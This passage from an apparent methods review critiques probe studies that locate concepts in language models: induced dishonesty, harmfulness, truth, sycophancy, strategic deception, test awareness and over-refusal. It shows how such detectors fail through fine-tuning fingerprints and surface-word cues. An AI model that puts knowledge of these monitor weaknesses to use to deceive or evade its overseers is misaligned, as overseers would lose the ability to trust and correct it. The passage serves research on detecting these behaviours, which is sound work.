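The researchers also trained probes on random labels and on random input tokens, then tested them on the real test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. They conclude that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. But like a shuffled-label null, this control would give about 50% no matter how much the probe could memorize. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, warns that one of its own controls, which scores exactly 0.500 by construction, "cannot fail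 and should never be offered as evidence on its own".

In a third, more informative control, Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations before training the probe, which limited the number of weights it could use. In Llama, a probe with 80 weights instead of 4,096 was 82% accurate at layer 1, 80% at layer 15 and 88% at layer 32. A probe that small can't memorize much, so the concept must be fairly easy to read from the activations.

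Fifty stories of 32 sentences each, with only two sentences per story expressing the concept, were meant to show that the model does more than count words. At layer 13, the last-token probe's output rose during those two sentences and fell afterward. A probe on the running average of all activations so far didn't show this pattern, because the other 30 sentences diluted it. This shows that a running average tracks a concept poorly through a long text, but not that layer 13 is better than the input, since both probes used layer 13. A fairer test would average the input embeddings of the current sentence alone.

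### Dishonesty induced by fine-tuning

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) includes more controls than most studies in this sample. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers to questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA and another on plausible but incorrect answers, then used probes to distinguish the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones. AUROC reached 1.000 by layer 1, 2 or 3 in four models and 0.9997 by layer 23 in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. Zolfaghari calls this synthetic dishonesty because the experiment doesn't show that the model knows the right answer and hides it.

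| Control | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.495–0.500 |
| Response length | 0.487–0.522 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.577–0.591 |
| Same probing procedure on the original models | 0.725–0.838 |
| Two copies fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty | 0.99–1.00 |
| Transfer to questions from MMLU, another benchmark | 0.913–1.000 |
| Transfer to paraphrased TruthfulQA questions | 0.52–0.59 |

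The fifth control is the most damaging. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these copies apart almost perfectly from layer 1. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, evidently leaves a distinctive pattern in each copy's activations. We would therefore expect a perfect score for honest against dishonest copies even if the probe detected only which copy the activations came from.

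Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from honesty, because the two directions had an average cosine below 0.05, but the "honesty" direction could still be nothing more than a fingerprint. The control measured the difference between one pair of copies. The honest and dishonest copies are a different pair with their own fingerprint, and two unrelated fingerprints could easily point in different directions. A better test would fine-tune several honest and several dishonest copies, and test the probe on copies that weren't used to train it.

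A fingerprint would also explain the transfer to MMLU, since it could be present whatever the question. The failure on paraphrases is harder to explain. Zolfaghari takes it to mean that the direction depends on the wording of the questions, but MMLU questions differ from those in TruthfulQA far more than paraphrases do. The paraphrase test may have used activations from a single copy, which would remove the fingerprint and leave little else to detect.

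Steering the models along the direction gave inconclusive results. The effects were small and inconsistent, and stronger steering often made the models repeat the same few words.

### Harmfulness during OLMo's training

Maruyama and Pace studied how directions for harmfulness change while a model trains. An automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected their exploratory report, but the experiments are useful. They took 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from initialization to the final instruction-tuned model, and computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harmful prompt, using harmless prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca. All the directions came from layer 15, which had the highest AUROC in the final model, so the study does not examine emergence across layers.

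Maruyama and Pace expected AUROC to rise with training, but it was already about 0.9 or higher near initialization and stayed close to its maximum throughout. The trained model therefore barely beat an untrained one, so the result fails this control. They attribute the high early score to a few distinctive words.

When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early AUROC was lower, between 0.6 and 0.8, and rose during training. This is better evidence that training produced something useful. On Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, the untrained model scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

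The harmfulness directions changed a lot during training, but most of the change wasn't specific to harm. The average activations for all seven harmful categories and for the harmless prompts moved at the same checkpoints, and the pattern of similarity between checkpoints was nearly identical for every category. Maruyama and Pace conclude that training reshapes the whole space, and that the harmfulness directions move with it. A researcher who tracked only one harmfulness direction could easily mistake this general shift for the development of a concept.

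In a control with random labels, AUROC averaged 0.512 over 20 runs, but individual runs at late checkpoints scored far above or below chance. In another control, a direction for the truth of statements about cities scored much lower than the harmfulness directions at first and improved gradually. This is consistent with harmfulness being easier to detect from single words than truth is.

### Malicious prompts from new datasets

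A harmfulness probe should also detect harmful prompts from datasets it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of seven models, using Alpaca for harmless prompts and one of two datasets for harmful ones. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same sources. On HarmBench, which was not used in training, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of harmful prompts, and on AdvBench between 0.4% and 43.4%.

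A badly placed threshold could cause some of this, because every prompt in those two benchmarks is harmful. But the threshold is probably not the only problem, because one probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones. It flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts from the unseen dataset Dolly, 13.0% of HarmBench and 16.7% of AdvBench.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of the harmful ones correctly. The information was available in the models, so the probes failed because of what they learned from their training data.

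Wang and colleagues also compared layers, testing on AdvBench:

| Model | Layer | Same sources | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

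They emphasize that all layers fail in a similar way. In the table, however, accuracy on familiar sources rises by only 2 to 6 points after the first layer, while accuracy on AdvBench rises by 14 to 18 points at the best later layer. Deeper layers may therefore add something that the usual depth curve doesn't show, although the probes would still be useless as detectors.

### Truth and negation

Claims about truth have survived comparison with an untrained model better than claims about harm. Bao and colleagues made that comparison for truth in Llama-3.1-8B, but only at layer 12. They chose that layer because the variance between true and false statements was largest there relative to the variance within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio peaked clearly for only one topic, Spanish–English translation, so the depth at which truth becomes readable can depend on the topic as well as the model.

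Bao and colleagues mainly tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements still worked on negated ones. For Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues argue that the probes failed because weaker models represent truth inconsistently, not because the probes were bad. The four types of probe they tried gave similar results in the more capable models, which supports this explanation.

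The argument is plausible, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, so a topic could pass with a score too low to be useful in practice. The failures in weaker models may also mean that the probes there tracked how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true.

### Refusal, sycophancy and strategic deception

Some work on refusal claims that particular "safety layers" recognize malicious requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares activations for pairs of ordinary requests with activations for pairs of one ordinary and one malicious request. The two kinds of pair look alike in the lowest layers and then diverge sharply, which the paper treats as direct evidence that safety layers have switched on. Pairs of ordinary requests are a sensible baseline, but malicious requests also differ from ordinary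 ones in topic and wording, which could contribute to the divergence. The similarity in the lowest layers also doesn't show that those layers "cannot identify malicious content", as the paper claims. In Wang and colleagues' study, a probe on the first layer separated malicious from ordinary requests with at least 94% accuracy, though probably by using surface cues.

Other studies suggest that recognizing harm and refusing happen in different places. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that can skip layers to save computation. A probe at layer 16 detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.946. In a pair of example runs, the probe strongly identified the prompt as harmful, but a later choice about which layers to run reversed the outcome. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looks for the attention components that contribute most to refusal. These were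 in the last fifth of the network in its Llama and Qwen models, but spread between 12% and 60% of the way through in Gemma. The paper compares its interventions with random ones and notes that they don't establish a complete causal circuit.

Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, choose layers in different ways. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probe accuracy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) takes the layer where adding the user's opinion changes the predicted answer most. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes the layer with the widest usable range of steering, which was layer 15, 13 or 12 depending on the model. It also reports that the layers where steering increased sycophancy most were usually not those where it reduced it most. Each of these measures always yields a "critical layer", and that layer may differ from one measure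 to another.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) ran a text baseline on models that write out their reasoning. The probe beat the baseline by 15.2% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but the baseline beat the probe by 8.7% in Falcon-H1R, so testing only one model would have been misleading about the other. The paper suggests that Falcon's sycophancy may be mainly a matter of wording, or that the relevant signal lies in parts of the model it did not probe.

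In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained deception probes to detect when a model was arguing for an incorrect answer. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers at over 90% in the best models, and then fell slightly. Accuracy can start low even if the concept doesn't emerge across layers, as with the last-token probe for ambition, so input embeddings averaged over the whole argument would be a better starting point for the curve.

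Boxo and colleagues also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that predicted deception, depending on the model. This could mean that the models have a rich representation of deception, or that deceptive arguments differ from honest ones in many ways and a probe can use any one of those differences to tell them apart.

### The count

The table also includes claims from earlier sections. It leaves out the studies of refusal, sycophancy and strategic deception just described, most of which locate a layer by steering, patching or similarity instead of a depth curve. It includes Kazei's study because that study compared probes for refusals and wrong answers with several text baselines. Several of the results for the evaluation-awareness claims come from Noël's re-examination.

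| Claim | Random labels or directions | Input text | Model without the relevant training | Location or abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, last 3–7% of depth (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros) | – | – | – | – |
| Harmful intent, layers 8–32 (Mohammad and Bayazıt) | Survived | Unclear | – | – |
| Ambition, all layers after the embeddings (Abdelwahab and colleagues) | Survived | Survived | – | – |
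| Induced dishonesty, layers 1–3 in most models (Zolfaghari) | Survived | Survived | Failed | – |
| Harmfulness in OLMo, layer 15 (Maruyama and Pace) | Unclear | – | Failed | – |
| Malicious prompts, usually last layer (re-examined by Wang and colleagues) | – | Failed | – | – |
| Truth, early-middle layers (Marks and Tegmark) | – | – | Survived | – |
| Truth, layer 12 (Bao and colleagues) | – | – | Survived | – |
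| Correct medical answers, best layer (Mishra and colleagues) | Survived | Unclear | – | Unclear |
| Being tested, layer 23 of 80 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Survived | Failed | – | – |
| Being tested, earlier in larger models (Manek) | Failed | Failed | – | Failed |
| Being tested, best layer (Heidari and colleagues) | Survived | – | – | – |
| Coming refusal or error, best layer (Kazei) | – | Survived | – | – |
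| Credibility and six other concepts, phase transition between zones (Henry) | Unclear | – | – | Failed |
| **Tested** | **9 of 14** | **8 of 14** | **4 of 14** | **3 of 14** |
| **Survived** | **6** | **3** | **2** | **0** |

A few of these judgments are debatable. Zolfaghari's text baselines measured only length and vocabulary variety, but the claim counts as surviving because the original models also scored well below the fine-tuned ones under the same probing procedure. Kazei's probes clearly outperformed the text baseline in two of three models. The OLMo directions failed on the original prompts but would have done better on the reworded ones.

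Counting every "unclear" as a survivor would raise the totals to 8 of 9 for random labels or directions, 5 of 8 for text, and 1 of 3 for location or abruptness. The total for models without the relevant training would stay at 2 of 4. No claim was tested in all four columns. Henry withdrew the claim of a phase transition after testing it, and the one location or abruptness claim that would survive this count is about a best layer, not an abrupt change.
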